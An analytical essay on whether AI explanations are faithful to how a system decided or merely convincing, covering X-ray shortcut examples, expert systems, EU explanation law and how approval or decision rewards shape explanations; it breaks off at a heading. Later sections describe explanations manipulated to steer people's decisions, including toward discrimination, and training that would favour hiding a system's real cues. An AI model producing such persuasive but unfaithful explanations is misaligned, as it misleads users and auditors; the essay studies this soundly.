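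Both systems would pass the usual checks. The clouding is real and is good evidence of pneumonia, and erasing it from the image would change either system's answer. The doctor supplies the medical rule connecting clouding with pneumonia and naturally assumes the system followed it too. The mistake would become apparent only when a patient with a pacemaker arrived.

The second system's explanation is faithful about the evidence but leaves out the rule the system applies to it. Highlights nearly always have this gap. Yeo and colleagues observe that scores for parts of the input show which features matter, but not how the model processes them. Adding the rule would make the explanation more faithful and the bad reasoning obvious: "There is a large bright patch, and I treat any large bright patch as pneumonia."

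### When either of two reasons would have been enough

A conclusion can also have more than one sufficient reason, which philosophers call overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the centre. The four corner legs would be enough to hold the table up, and so would the centre leg by itself. Similarly, a person may have two reasons for a belief, either of which would have been enough.

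Suppose the X-ray system responds to both the clouded lung and the ward code, and either is enough for it to diagnose pneumonia. An explanation that cites only the clouding is sound and names something the system used. But leaving out the ward code matters, because the system will also diagnose pneumonia in the next patient on the ward, whose lungs are clear.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reduces the problem to a tiny model. The model copies an input *X*, which is 0 or 1, to two internal parts, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. The table compares its output with what two incomplete accounts of the model would predict.

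| Test | Model's output | "The output copies *A*" | "The output copies *B*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *X* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *X* = 0, with *A* forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *X* = 0, with *B* forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both accounts fit perfectly on ordinary inputs. They are also equally simple, so preferring the simpler one does not help. A researcher can show that both are incomplete only by forcing one part to change on its own. When such tests have not been done, the paper recommends reporting every account that fits instead of picking one.

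Language models can often reach an answer another way, by drawing on what they learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that models may still predict a text's sentiment after someone removes every word that expresses it. Deleting a step from a chain of thought has the same weakness, since the model may still have the information in that step.

In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model relied on a reasoning step by trying to remove the knowledge in that step from the model. They adjusted the model's parameters to make the step much less likely, then asked the question again without a chain of thought. If the answer changed, they counted the step as faithful. Across four models and four sets of questions, unlearning at least one step changed the answer in 22% to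 71% of cases. In the remaining cases, the explanation may have been unfaithful, but the unlearning may also have failed, or the model may have had another valid route to the answer, so the figures are a lower bound on faithfulness.

Sometimes one reason alone produces a belief, but another would have produced it if the first had been absent. The philosopher Marshall Swain argues that the belief is based on this backup reason too. On his view, the belief of Lehrer's lawyer in his client's innocence would be based on the argument as well as the cards. If the lawyer had still believed it without the cards, his desire to believe otherwise could not have been blocking the argument, which would have convinced him.

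Joseph Tolliver objects to Swain's theory with the case of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates the period of its swing from it. If she had held both beliefs without measuring the length, she could have worked out the length from the period. The theory therefore seems to imply that she bases her belief about the length on her belief about the period, when she actually inferred the period from the length.

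An X-ray system that examines the lungs only when it finds no legible ward code also has a backup reason for its diagnosis. Removing either the code or the clouding in the lungs doesn't change the diagnosis, because the system can still use the other. A system that always uses both would give the same results, so a researcher would have to look inside the network to tell the systems apart. For a patient with a legible code, an explanation that cited the clouding would be unfaithful, because the first system never examined the lungs.

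### Do convincing explanations tend to be faithful?

The distinction would matter less in practice if convincing explanations were nearly always faithful. Two studies from 2024 gave some grounds for optimism. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (Lu and Ma, 2024) compared six ways of scoring the importance of words for BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models. In place of a human expert, GPT-4 ranked the words by how much they supported each prediction. Two of the methods, Shapley values and LIME, did well on both faithfulness and agreement with GPT-4. Shapley values average a word's effect over different combinations of the other words, and LIME fits a simple model to altered copies of the text.

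GPT-4's own rankings also scored well on faithfulness, although it had no access to the other models' computations. For BERT's predictions of news topics, the rankings had a comprehensiveness score of 0.58, compared with 0.13 to 0.44 for the four methods based on attention or gradients. BERT presumably relied on many of the same words a person would choose, so GPT-4 could identify many of them by guessing which words indicated the topic.

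The evidence that GPT-4 agrees with the explanation methods is weaker than it looks. Their full word rankings were only weakly correlated. Lu and Ma emphasise that the top four words from Shapley values and LIME overlapped with GPT-4's by more than 60% on two of the datasets. But the texts in those datasets averaged seven to nine words, so two random choices of four words would overlap by roughly 45% to 55%.

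Yeo and colleagues, who compared the activations behind answers and explanations, also had GPT-4o rate how plausible the explanations were. Plausibility and faithfulness were positively correlated on both tasks, though they urge caution because they tested only six models. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions tended to do better on both measures, but this does not show that a given model's more convincing explanations are its more faithful ones. For example, 40% of a weak model's explanations might be convincing and 30% faithful, compared with 80% and 70% for a strong model. The two properties could still be unrelated within each model.

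Later studies support the pattern across models. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested 75 models and found that larger and more capable ones gave more faithful explanations on every measure used. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to change a text just enough to reverse their own classification of it. An edit counted as faithful if the model then reversed its answer. The study also measured how many of the edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence. Model size correlated at 0.87 with faithfulness and at 0.78 with agreement with the words people marked.

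However, when Kalyvas and colleagues told a model to identify the key evidence before editing, its edits matched the human evidence better but reversed its answer less often. The instruction made the explanations more plausible without making them more faithful.

Plausibility and faithfulness are weakly related within individual chains of thought. Tutek and colleagues asked people to rate how well particular steps supported the model's answer. Across 100 cases, the ratings had a correlation of 0.15 with the effect of making the model unlearn the step. The correlation rose to 0.27 when the researchers excluded steps whose unlearning had made the original answer more likely.

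In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people to identify which step in a model's reasoning had influenced a later one. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where participants largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time.

Explanations can also become more faithful without people rating them as more plausible. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) trained models so that their answers and explanations would depend on the same parts of the input. Three people rated the plausibility of 80 explanations, and the average was 2.92 out of 3 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones. However, the original models' average was already so close to the maximum that the ratings could hardly have shown an improvement.

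All these correlations depend on how researchers measure each property. *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) scores medical explanations partly by their similarity to an expert's. A blank explanation scored 0.31 on a standard measure of similarity, so *LExT* adds a weighting for shared medical terms. On its scales, an explanation about transplanting kidneys from elderly donors scored 0.87 for plausibility and 0.47 for faithfulness.

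Measures of faithfulness can also contradict each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases in which two criteria rank explanations of the same output in opposite orders. This can happen when the output is overdetermined. In the film review where either "Iran" or "Tehran" is enough for a "negative" rating, "Iran" scores very well on sufficiency but very badly on comprehensiveness. "Disappointed" might score slightly better on comprehensiveness and much worse on sufficiency. Someone who finds "disappointed" more plausible would then conclude that plausibility and faithfulness agree if they measured comprehensiveness, but that they conflict if they measured sufficiency.

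### Wrong and biased outputs

A strong correlation between plausibility and faithfulness on ordinary cases would not show that convincing explanations are faithful when it matters most. If a model relies on the evidence a person would use, an explanation that sounds right to people will often be faithful too. But if it relies on something a person would not use, such as a ward code, a faithful explanation will sound wrong to people, and they will be convinced only by a false one that leaves the code out.

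Suppose a system that reads X-rays relies on the lungs in 950 of 1,000 cases and on the ward code in the other 50. Its explanations usually cite the lungs, regardless of which it used.

| | System used the lungs | System used the ward code | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing and faithful | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Convincing but unfaithful | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Unconvincing but faithful | 0 | 5 | 5 |
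| Neither | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Across all 1,000 cases, 95% of the convincing explanations are faithful, compared with 9% of the unconvincing ones, and the correlation between the two properties is 0.67. But in the 50 cases where the system used the ward code, the correlation is −1, because every convincing explanation is unfaithful and every unconvincing one is faithful.

Such cases can be missed in real datasets in the same way. In Lu and Ma's study, the models were right 90% to 98% of the time on the two sets of short texts, so the results mostly reflect correct predictions. Measuring accuracy alone would not reveal a bias either, because a system that uses the ward code will often be right.

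People do not reliably notice when they move from an ordinary case to a bad one. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong predictions, and fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive than when they were neutral or absent.

A random check may also miss the problem. If the system uses the ward code in 5% of cases, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. The hospital could learn more by adding the ward code to X-rays of healthy lungs and reading the system's output.

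## Whether a sound justification is enough without faithfulness

Suppose the X-ray system relied on the ward code, but the doctor receives a sound argument for pneumonia that the system never used. Some researchers think this argument is all the doctor needs. Engineers faced a similar choice decades ago with expert systems, programs that solve problems by applying rules collected from specialists.

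### Replaying the rules or building a new argument

*A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) describes how MYCIN, a 1970s expert system for infectious diseases, generated explanations. If a doctor asked how it had concluded that an organism was pneumococcus, the program translated the rules it had applied into English. If the doctor asked why it was requesting a piece of information, it displayed its current goal and the rule that used that information.

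Explanations that replayed an expert system's rules were faithful almost by construction, but long chains of rules did not form a coherent argument. They also left out the reasons for the rules. Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, pointed out that programmers need those reasons to write the program, but the program can run without them, so they do not appear in its code. A replay therefore shows what the program did, but not why doing so was reasonable.

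Wick and Thompson proposed a different design in *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989) and developed it in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992). They thought that replaying a system's rules suited the engineers who maintained it better than the people who used it. In their view, a good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information that supports the result.

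In the REX prototype, the expert system solved the problem and passed some clues about its reasoning to a separate program. That program then used its own knowledge of the subject to build a line of reasoning from the data to the same conclusion, and another component put this reasoning into words.

According to *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994), this design meant that users could get an argument they understood even when the system's own strategy was too complicated for them. Engineers could therefore choose a strategy without worrying about how it would look in an explanation. An explainer that tried to justify rules the system had learned from experience might also discover exceptions to them. Wick adds that human experts do something similar when they remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from textbooks and other knowledge.

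REX's design gave up the guarantee that the explanation described the system. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, call this guarantee "fidelity" and list it first among their requirements. They argue that people can trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning, so the explainer must work from the same knowledge that solved the problem. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, raise the practical objection that REX had to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning to produce an explanation.

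Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, went further than Wick and Thompson. Their tool, RIETO, ignored the system's reasoning completely. It explained plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe, and a user could click on any detail of a plan and ask "Why?" The tool then searched a knowledge base in four steps:

1. Find the rules about that detail, such as the size of the cutting insert.
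2. Keep the rules that apply to this part and this machine.
3. Keep those that agree with the plan.
4. Show the most specific one.

In one session, the tool answered that a cut of medium thickness calls for a square insert of size 15. When the user asked for the source, it cited a textbook. If no applicable rule supported the plan, the tool showed the rules that supported something else.

Kühn and Birk ask whether such a tool deceives its users. They accept that developers need to see the system's actual reasoning to check that it works properly, but argue that a user mainly needs to know whether the plan is good. In their view, the user is misled if the plan with the best arguments is far from the plan that works best in practice, and it matters much less whether those arguments resemble the system's reasoning. They also expect the explainer to assess plans better than the planner, since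 it examines one detail at a time and can consider rules that the planner had to ignore, but they did not test this.

### The case for justification

More than thirty years later, Babic and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a moral route. Their argument has five steps:

1. An answer to "why this decision?" can give the reasons that moved the decision-maker (motivating reasons) or the reasons that favour the decision (normative reasons).
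2. For complex models, the usual explanation methods promise the first kind and fail to deliver it.
3. Trust does not require the first kind.
4. Whether a decision treats someone acceptably depends on the second kind.
5. Decision-makers therefore owe the people affected a justification. If a model is both reliable and justifiable, people can trust it even if nobody can explain it.

Babic and colleagues describe a model that rejects a loan application from Steve. The explanation method LIME fits a simple linear model that also rejects him, then presents that model's weights as the explanation. Another applicant, Stacey, would get different weights, because a straight line can match a curve near one point but not everywhere. They conclude that the explanation Steve received is a rationalisation.

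Two examples support the third step. Doctors and patients trust paracetamol because of testing and the institutions behind it, although scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Understanding is not enough for trust either. A hypothetical program for allocating donated organs could be simple, transparent and otherwise fair, but cut a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. People would trust this program less once they understood it.

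The fourth step draws on American appeals courts. An appeals judge generally accepts the facts as the trial court found them and checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are legally sound. Even if she suspects that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police, she does not review that. In a footnote, Babic and colleagues recognise an exception for evidence that the trial judge took a bribe.

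Their example is Tom, who is low in a queue for a kidney and wants to know why. A list of model weights would not help him. A justification would cover how much he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many years of good health he would gain compared with other patients. It might also rest on principles that hold whatever the consequences, such as the principle that his race must play no part.

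In an extreme version, the queue for organs has 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, and 50 Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. The white patients fill the first 50 places, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this order. They consider one defence, that the places were drawn at random, but they think a lottery is normally the wrong way to allocate organs.

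This defence shows that soundness and faithfulness are not always separable, because a justification that appeals to how the system decided must be faithful to be sound. "The order was random" supports Tom's place in the queue only if the order was random. There are about 10<sup>29</sup> ways to divide 100 places between two groups of 50, and only one of them puts every white patient first, so Tom would have very good reason to disbelieve that the order was random. The principle that race must play no part also concerns how the order was decided.

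The second step is also too weak to support the conclusion. LIME may fail to describe a complex model, but researchers can still learn some of the model's motivating reasons, if not all of them, for instance by swapping the ward codes on two X-rays.

Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should automate the writing of justifications for AI systems, because facts alone cannot settle which moral principles to apply. Their argument is about people who answer for a system, so it gives less support to a chatbot that defends its own output.

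### Arguments for either side

A capable language model can argue for almost anything. In Palta and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o wrote arguments both for and against each of 200 answers, whether the answer was right or wrong. If an explainer would make a good-looking case for any answer, its case for a particular answer is hardly evidence that the answer is right.

Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose an X-ray system is right 80% of the time, and a hospital can choose between two explainers. The first analyzes the image without access to the system's answer. Its findings make a convincing case for that answer in 90% of the cases where the system is right and 20% of those where it is wrong. The second receives the answer with instructions to defend it, and makes a convincing case 98% of the time when the system is right and 95% when it is wrong.

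| Explainer | Convincing and right, per 1,000 cases | Convincing and wrong, per 1,000 cases | Chance that a convincing case is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the answer | 720 | 40 | 95% |
| Defends the answer | 784 | 190 | 80% |

The second explainer doesn't leave the doctor any better off. The two explainers might give identically worded arguments, so the doctor needs to know how the explainer found its argument.

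The best reply is that an argument's origin stops mattering once the recipient can check the argument completely. A machine-checked proof is equally good wherever it came from, and so is the argument that Lehrer's lawyer found after consulting the cards. A sound argument also has no known defeaters, so a one-sided case for a wrong answer will often be unsound. But most recipients cannot search for everything the explainer left out.

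When they can't, they need an explainer that can give reasons against the answer. This ability is different from faithfulness. RIETO had it to some extent. A user could propose a different value and ask "Why not?", and the tool would show the rules for and against each option. Its answers to "Why?" were more one-sided, because the third step of its search removed any rule that opposed the plan if another rule supported it. An independent explainer of this kind may be a better check on an answer than a faithful account of how the system reached it, since a faithful account can repeat the system's mistakes.

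### A hidden cause that wrongs people

Suppose a lender's system rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity. She also has debts so large that a fair lender would have rejected her. The lender can give her a sound justification that mentions only the debts. Many people would say the lender has still wronged her by treating her ethnicity as a reason to refuse her.

Babic and colleagues could reply that discrimination can be detected from the pattern of decisions, without examining the model's internals. They imagine that doctors treat the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, and that Black patients turn out to be four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The white patients might be sicker, in which case the justification would still hold, or the doctors might more often miss serious illness in Black patients, which could undermine it. Someone could find out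 which explanation is right by examining the patients who were turned away.

This reply works well when the effect is large and the records are good, but less well when the cause is rare or unexpected. Nobody would think to compare drivers of red sports cars with everyone else unless they already suspected the rule, and the program could give a true medical reason for every driver it moved down the queue. The example shows that understanding a system can reduce trust in it, which is a benefit here because the trust was misplaced.

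The bribery exception also suggests that the actual cause of a decision can make it wrong, even when the trial judge's written reasons are good. Appeals courts can usually ignore motives because other procedures deal with corrupt or biased judges. Someone has to check AI systems for similar problems, and they need faithful information about what caused the systems' decisions.

### The next case

Another objection Kühn and Birk raise to their own tool is that a convincing explanation does not guarantee that the system will apply the same knowledge to similar problems. A sound argument from the clouded lung may settle this patient's diagnosis. But a doctor who takes it as a description of how the system works will expect the system to output "no pneumonia" for the next patient on the ward, whose lungs are clear. The system will instead respond to the ward code again.

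Once a judge has published her reasons, lawyers can cite them in the next case, and other judges can complain if she ignores them. But a justification that somebody else writes for an AI system doesn't constrain what the system does next.

The natural reply is Babic and colleagues' requirement that a system be reliable. If testing shows that a system is right 90% of the time, the doctor knows roughly what to expect from it without knowing how it works, as with paracetamol.

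But reliability is an average over the cases in the test. A system that is right for 900 of 1,000 patients might be right for 855 of the 900 patients on other wards and only 45 of the 100 on ward 6. It might also do worse at a new hospital, as Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network did. More testing can reveal such weaknesses only if it includes the right patients, and testers who know that the system reads ward codes know which patients to include.

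### What would have changed the decision

People who want to contest a decision often need to know what would have led to a different one. Suppose the lender justifies rejecting Steve by citing his debts, which are a good reason to refuse him, but the system actually rejected him because he had recently moved house. Steve spends a year paying off the debts, moves again, and gets another rejection. With a faithful explanation, he could have stayed at the same address, or argued that moving house is a poor reason to refuse someone a loan.

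One reply is that Steve can contest the decision on its merits. If he shows a human reviewer that he is likely to repay the loan, it does not matter why the system turned him down. Babic and colleagues suggest something similar, a system modelled on appeals in which people can apply for a justification when they want one. This works only if the reviewer considers the case afresh instead of putting the same data through the same system, and a lender may not want to pay for a fresh decision on every small loan.

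The lender could also give Steve what he needs by changing one item of his data at a time and running the system again. The result would be faithful on the one point that matters to him. Steve is not asking for a full explanation of the model, and Babic and colleagues may be right that nobody can give one for a complex model.

### When faithfulness is not enough either

The objections show why people sometimes need more than a sound justification. For scientists who use AI to study the world, a faithful explanation is not enough either, because it does not give them a sound account of their subject. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* argues that even a perfectly reliable model with a perfectly faithful explanation may not work as nature does.

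For example, a model could predict tides very well from the cycles in old tide tables. A faithful explanation would describe those cycles without mentioning the Moon's gravity. A more detailed explanation, down to individual circuits in the network, would only give the scientist more information about the network.

The paper distinguishes between a "how-actually" claim, that nature works as the model does, and a "how-possibly" claim, that nature might work this way and the hypothesis is worth testing. Reliability and faithfulness cannot establish a how-actually claim. Even a how-possibly claim needs outside support, such as an established theory, similar results from a system that scientists already understand, or the prospect of an experiment. Without that support, a scientist cannot tell whether a pattern in the model reflects nature or a quirk of the training data.

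One objection is that a model with a good enough track record gives us reason to believe its predictions, whatever its structure. The paper accepts this for predictions but not for explanations. For example, a harbour master can rely on the tide model to predict tides, even though a physicist cannot learn from it what causes them.

### What European law asks for

In the EU's AI Act, *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk) creates a right to an explanation of certain decisions that organisations base on the output of a high-risk AI system. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the "main elements" of the decision.

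The system's role is a matter of fact, so this part of the explanation has to be faithful, though only about how the organisation used the output. It could say, for example, that a bank employee saw the system's score and followed it. The article does not specify whether the "main elements" are the factors that produced the decision or the grounds on which the organisation defends it. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which favours the first reading. BEUC is a European consumer organisation that campaigned for this right, so its view is not neutral.

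The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is clearer on this question. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The GDPR entitled her to meaningful information about the logic involved. According to the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that makes such an assessment must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

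The words "actually applied" require faithfulness, so a sound argument for the refusal would not meet this standard if it played no part in the credit assessment. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that if the result Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer differed from the actual assessment, the company has to explain the actual one.

The court also wants people to be able to use the explanation, so handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is what Steve wanted to know. A company that relies on trade secrets must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

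The judgment leaves open whether the reasons behind a credit score are good. Its purpose is to let people find out what happened so they can challenge it, and other laws, such as those against discrimination, help determine whether the challenge succeeds. Babic and colleagues think a right to justification matters more than a right to explanation, but EU law provides a right to explanation instead for automated decisions involving personal data. If they are also right that nobody can recover the actual reasons for a complex model's output, companies may be unable to use such models lawfully for decisions like the one in this case.

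### Which property each purpose needs

The recipient has to understand the explanation in every case, but otherwise the requirements differ:

- **Checking one answer:** justificatory soundness. If the recipient cannot check the argument fully, it should come from an explainer that could also have argued against the answer.
- **Auditing a system:** faithfulness, across many cases and especially unusual ones.
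- **Contesting a decision:** faithfulness, to find out what the system used and what would have changed the result, and soundness, to judge whether those reasons were good enough.
- **Learning:** soundness for a student of the subject, and faithfulness for someone studying the model. A scientist who wants to learn about nature from a model needs a faithful explanation and independent evidence that nature works the same way.

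## What different rewards pay for

A developer who knows which property an explanation needs still has to work out how to train a model to produce explanations that have it. Tests of faithfulness are slow and disputed, and judging soundness usually takes an expert. Recording what people do after reading an explanation is much easier, so developers may reward explanations that get people to accept the system's answer, or explanations that are followed by good decisions.

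### The formulas

Let *x* be the case as the recipient sees it, including the system's answer if the recipient sees that too, and let *e* be the explanation. In its simplest form, an approval reward is the probability that the recipient accepts the answer:

approval reward = *P*(accept | *x*, *e*)

For a decision reward, let *a* be the recipient's action, *y* the truth about the case, and *U*(*a*, *y*) the utility of that action given that truth. The reward is the expected utility of what the recipient does, summed over the possible actions:

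decision reward = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *P*(*a* | *x*, *e*) *U*(*a*, *y*)

Suppose treating a patient with pneumonia and leaving a healthy patient untreated each have a utility of 1. Treating a healthy patient has a utility of 0.6, and missing a case of pneumonia has a utility of 0. The system outputs "pneumonia", and its explanation leads 80% of doctors to accept this and treat the patient. The approval reward is 0.8 whether or not the patient is ill. The decision reward is 0.8 if the patient has pneumonia, but 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68 if the patient is healthy. For a healthy patient, an explanation that persuaded only 30% of doctors would get a higher decision reward, 0.88.

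If *U* is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for any other, the decision reward is the probability that the recipient decides correctly. Shu and colleagues aimed to raise this probability when they used training to produce explanations that helped people recognise AI-written text. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) similarly judges a model's text by whether readers can use it to make forecasts with accurate probabilities.

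Neither formula contains a term for the model's computation, so if the hospital replaced its X-ray system with one that worked differently but gave the same answers, the same explanations would earn the same rewards. Neither formula contains a term for soundness either, although the decision reward depends on the patient's actual condition.

Some researchers have made acceptance an explicit objective. *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) describes a tool that chose explanations for people trading shares in a simulated market. On each of 60 virtual days, the tool predicted how a person would trade after seeing each of 512 combinations of heat maps and sentences, then showed the combination it expected to bring the person's trade closest to the one the AI favoured. The results suggested that this made people follow the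 AI more closely, and that they traded better when the AI's price predictions were accurate.

In a preliminary experiment, which explanations helped people more depended on the AI's accuracy. When the AI was right 75% of the time, people did better with explanations for only its most likely prediction than with explanations for every possible prediction, but the reverse was true when it was right 33% of the time.

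### Better decisions from false heat maps

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that classifies texts and explains each output with a heat map over the words. The map highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. For a film review, a user might see "movie" and "history" highlighted if the output is right, and two commas if it is wrong.

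Users would find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted commas, so they would accept more right outputs and reject more wrong ones. Their decisions would improve even though the heat maps would always mark randomly chosen parts of the text as important to the system. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore do not count better decisions as evidence of faithfulness.

They add that any correlation between plausibility and correctness will improve users' performance. This is true if users accept the same share of answers overall. If the explanations also make users accept more answers, the extra wrong answers they accept can cancel the gain.

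Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, built something close to the imaginary system. They first trained a small network to predict what people would decide after seeing a case, an AI recommendation and a score for each feature's supposed importance. They then made new explanations in three steps:

1. Start with random importance scores.
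2. Choose a target decision for the person. For this, the researchers used a method that combines the AI's recommendation with a human decision made without AI.
3. Adjust the scores until the network predicts that the person will make the target decision, while keeping the total on the side of the AI's recommendation.

This procedure did not use the AI model's workings, but people decided more accurately with these scores than with explanations from LIME or SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) in three of four tasks: predicting income, predicting reoffending and detecting biased text. The exception was detecting toxic text, where people were already more than 80% accurate. People rated the manipulated explanations about as transparent and useful as the ordinary ones.

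When Li and Yin used the same procedure with targets that discriminated by sex, race or political leaning, people's decisions became significantly less fair in three tasks. Again, the participants did not notice anything odd about the explanations.

An explanation can sometimes raise people's accuracy without looking better when the system is right. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Compared with no explanation, highlights from the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and random highlights raised it by 7. Random highlights do not indicate whether an answer is right, but they may have made people follow the AI more often, which improves accuracy if the AI is better at the task than people are.

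### Four ways to explain the same answers

A hypothetical example compares the rewards when a system can explain its answers in several ways. The system is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. Recipients accept 90% of answers that come with a convincing explanation and 30% of the rest, and they have no other way to tell which answers are right. They decide correctly when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one.

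**Always convincing.** When the system gives a convincing explanation every time, recipients accept 720 of the 800 right answers and reject only 20 of the 200 wrong ones. They decide correctly in 740 of the 1,000 cases, so decision accuracy is 0.74. Acceptance is 0.90.

The system gives a convincing explanation for every right answer and an unconvincing one for every wrong answer. The content of the explanations does not affect the result, so they could be Jacovi and Goldberg's heat maps. Recipients still accept 720 right answers but now reject 140 wrong ones. Decision accuracy rises to 0.86, and acceptance falls to 0.78.

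**Sound arguments only.** The system uses only true statements and makes the best case it can from them. For simplicity, suppose that every right answer has a sound and convincing argument, while the argument for a wrong answer always has a gap. Recipients spot the gap with probability *s*, and if they miss it, they find the argument as convincing as any other. They reject 20 + 120*s* of the wrong answers, so decision accuracy is 0.74 + 0.12*s* and acceptance is 0.90 − 0.12*s*.

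Under **faithful disclosure**, the system says what it relied on. In every wrong case, and in a share *q* of the right ones, it relied on a cue that recipients find suspicious, such as the ward code. Recipients accept only 30% of these answers. The disclosure leads them to reject 140 wrong answers, but also to reject 480*q* right answers that they would otherwise have accepted. Decision accuracy is 0.86 − 0.48*q* and acceptance is 0.78 − 0.48*q*.

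| How the system explains | Right answers accepted, of 800 | Wrong answers rejected, of 200 | Decision accuracy | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always convincing | 720 | 20 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Convincing only when right | 720 | 140 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Sound arguments, *s* = 0 | 720 | 20 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Sound arguments, *s* = 0.5 | 720 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Sound arguments, *s* = 1 | 720 | 140 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
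| Faithful disclosure, *q* = 0 | 720 | 140 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Faithful disclosure, *q* = 0.25 | 600 | 140 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Faithful disclosure, *q* = 0.5 | 480 | 140 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

An approval reward favours plausibility. Explanations that always convince recipients get the maximum reward of 0.90, and sound arguments match this only if recipients never spot a gap. A system that argues soundly gets less reward as recipients become better at checking arguments.

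### Soundness and checking

A decision reward favours sound arguments only to the extent that recipients can check them. If recipients cannot check them, a sound argument receives a reward of 0.74, the same as any other convincing text.

The value of *s* depends heavily on the task. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of deciding whether a maze has a way through. If an AI says that it does and highlights a path, a person can check whether the path crosses a wall. The paper compares this to computer science problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to find but are quick to check. If the AI says that there is no way through, however, no single path can prove it, and the person would have to search the maze.

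Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the answer, and that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to this. As with a machine-checked proof, how the AI found the answer does not matter. They reviewed 29 experimental comparisons to see whether a person with an AI did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five comparisons where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the pair also did better when the person saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

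Guo and colleagues think that this account is too narrow. An explanation can help even if no one can use it to verify the answer, for example by showing that the AI is unreliable on this kind of case, so that people rely more on their own knowledge. Disclosing the ward code likewise does not show whether the patient has pneumonia, but it gives the doctor a reason to look more closely.

### Faithfulness and suspicious cues

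A decision reward favours faithful disclosure only where the disclosed process helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. At *q* = 0.25, the system relies on the ward code in 200 right cases and 200 wrong ones. Rejecting those answers therefore creates as many errors as it prevents, and decision accuracy is 0.74, the same as if the system had always been convincing. When *q* is above 0.25, training on a decision reward would favour hiding the code's use.

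A suspicious cue can be informative. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) discuss a model that relied on the word "Chicago" to detect fake hotel reviews. The word was useful because the fake reviews in the data were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a review are less likely to name a particular street or neighbourhood. But relying on it looks like a mistake to most people, so a faithful explanation that highlighted "Chicago" could lead them to reject many right answers. Chen and colleagues suggest adding to the explanation how often the model is right when it relies on the word.

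They also prove that unless people know something about the task, an explanation derived from the model alone cannot help them recognise the model's errors any better than its answer does. They imagine an alien who knows no human language and sees that a model put an article in the sports category because of the word "basketball". The alien learns something about the model but still cannot tell whether the category is right. In the four-way comparison, faithful disclosure helps only because recipients already regard the ward code as a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia.

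### A signal with no reasons in it

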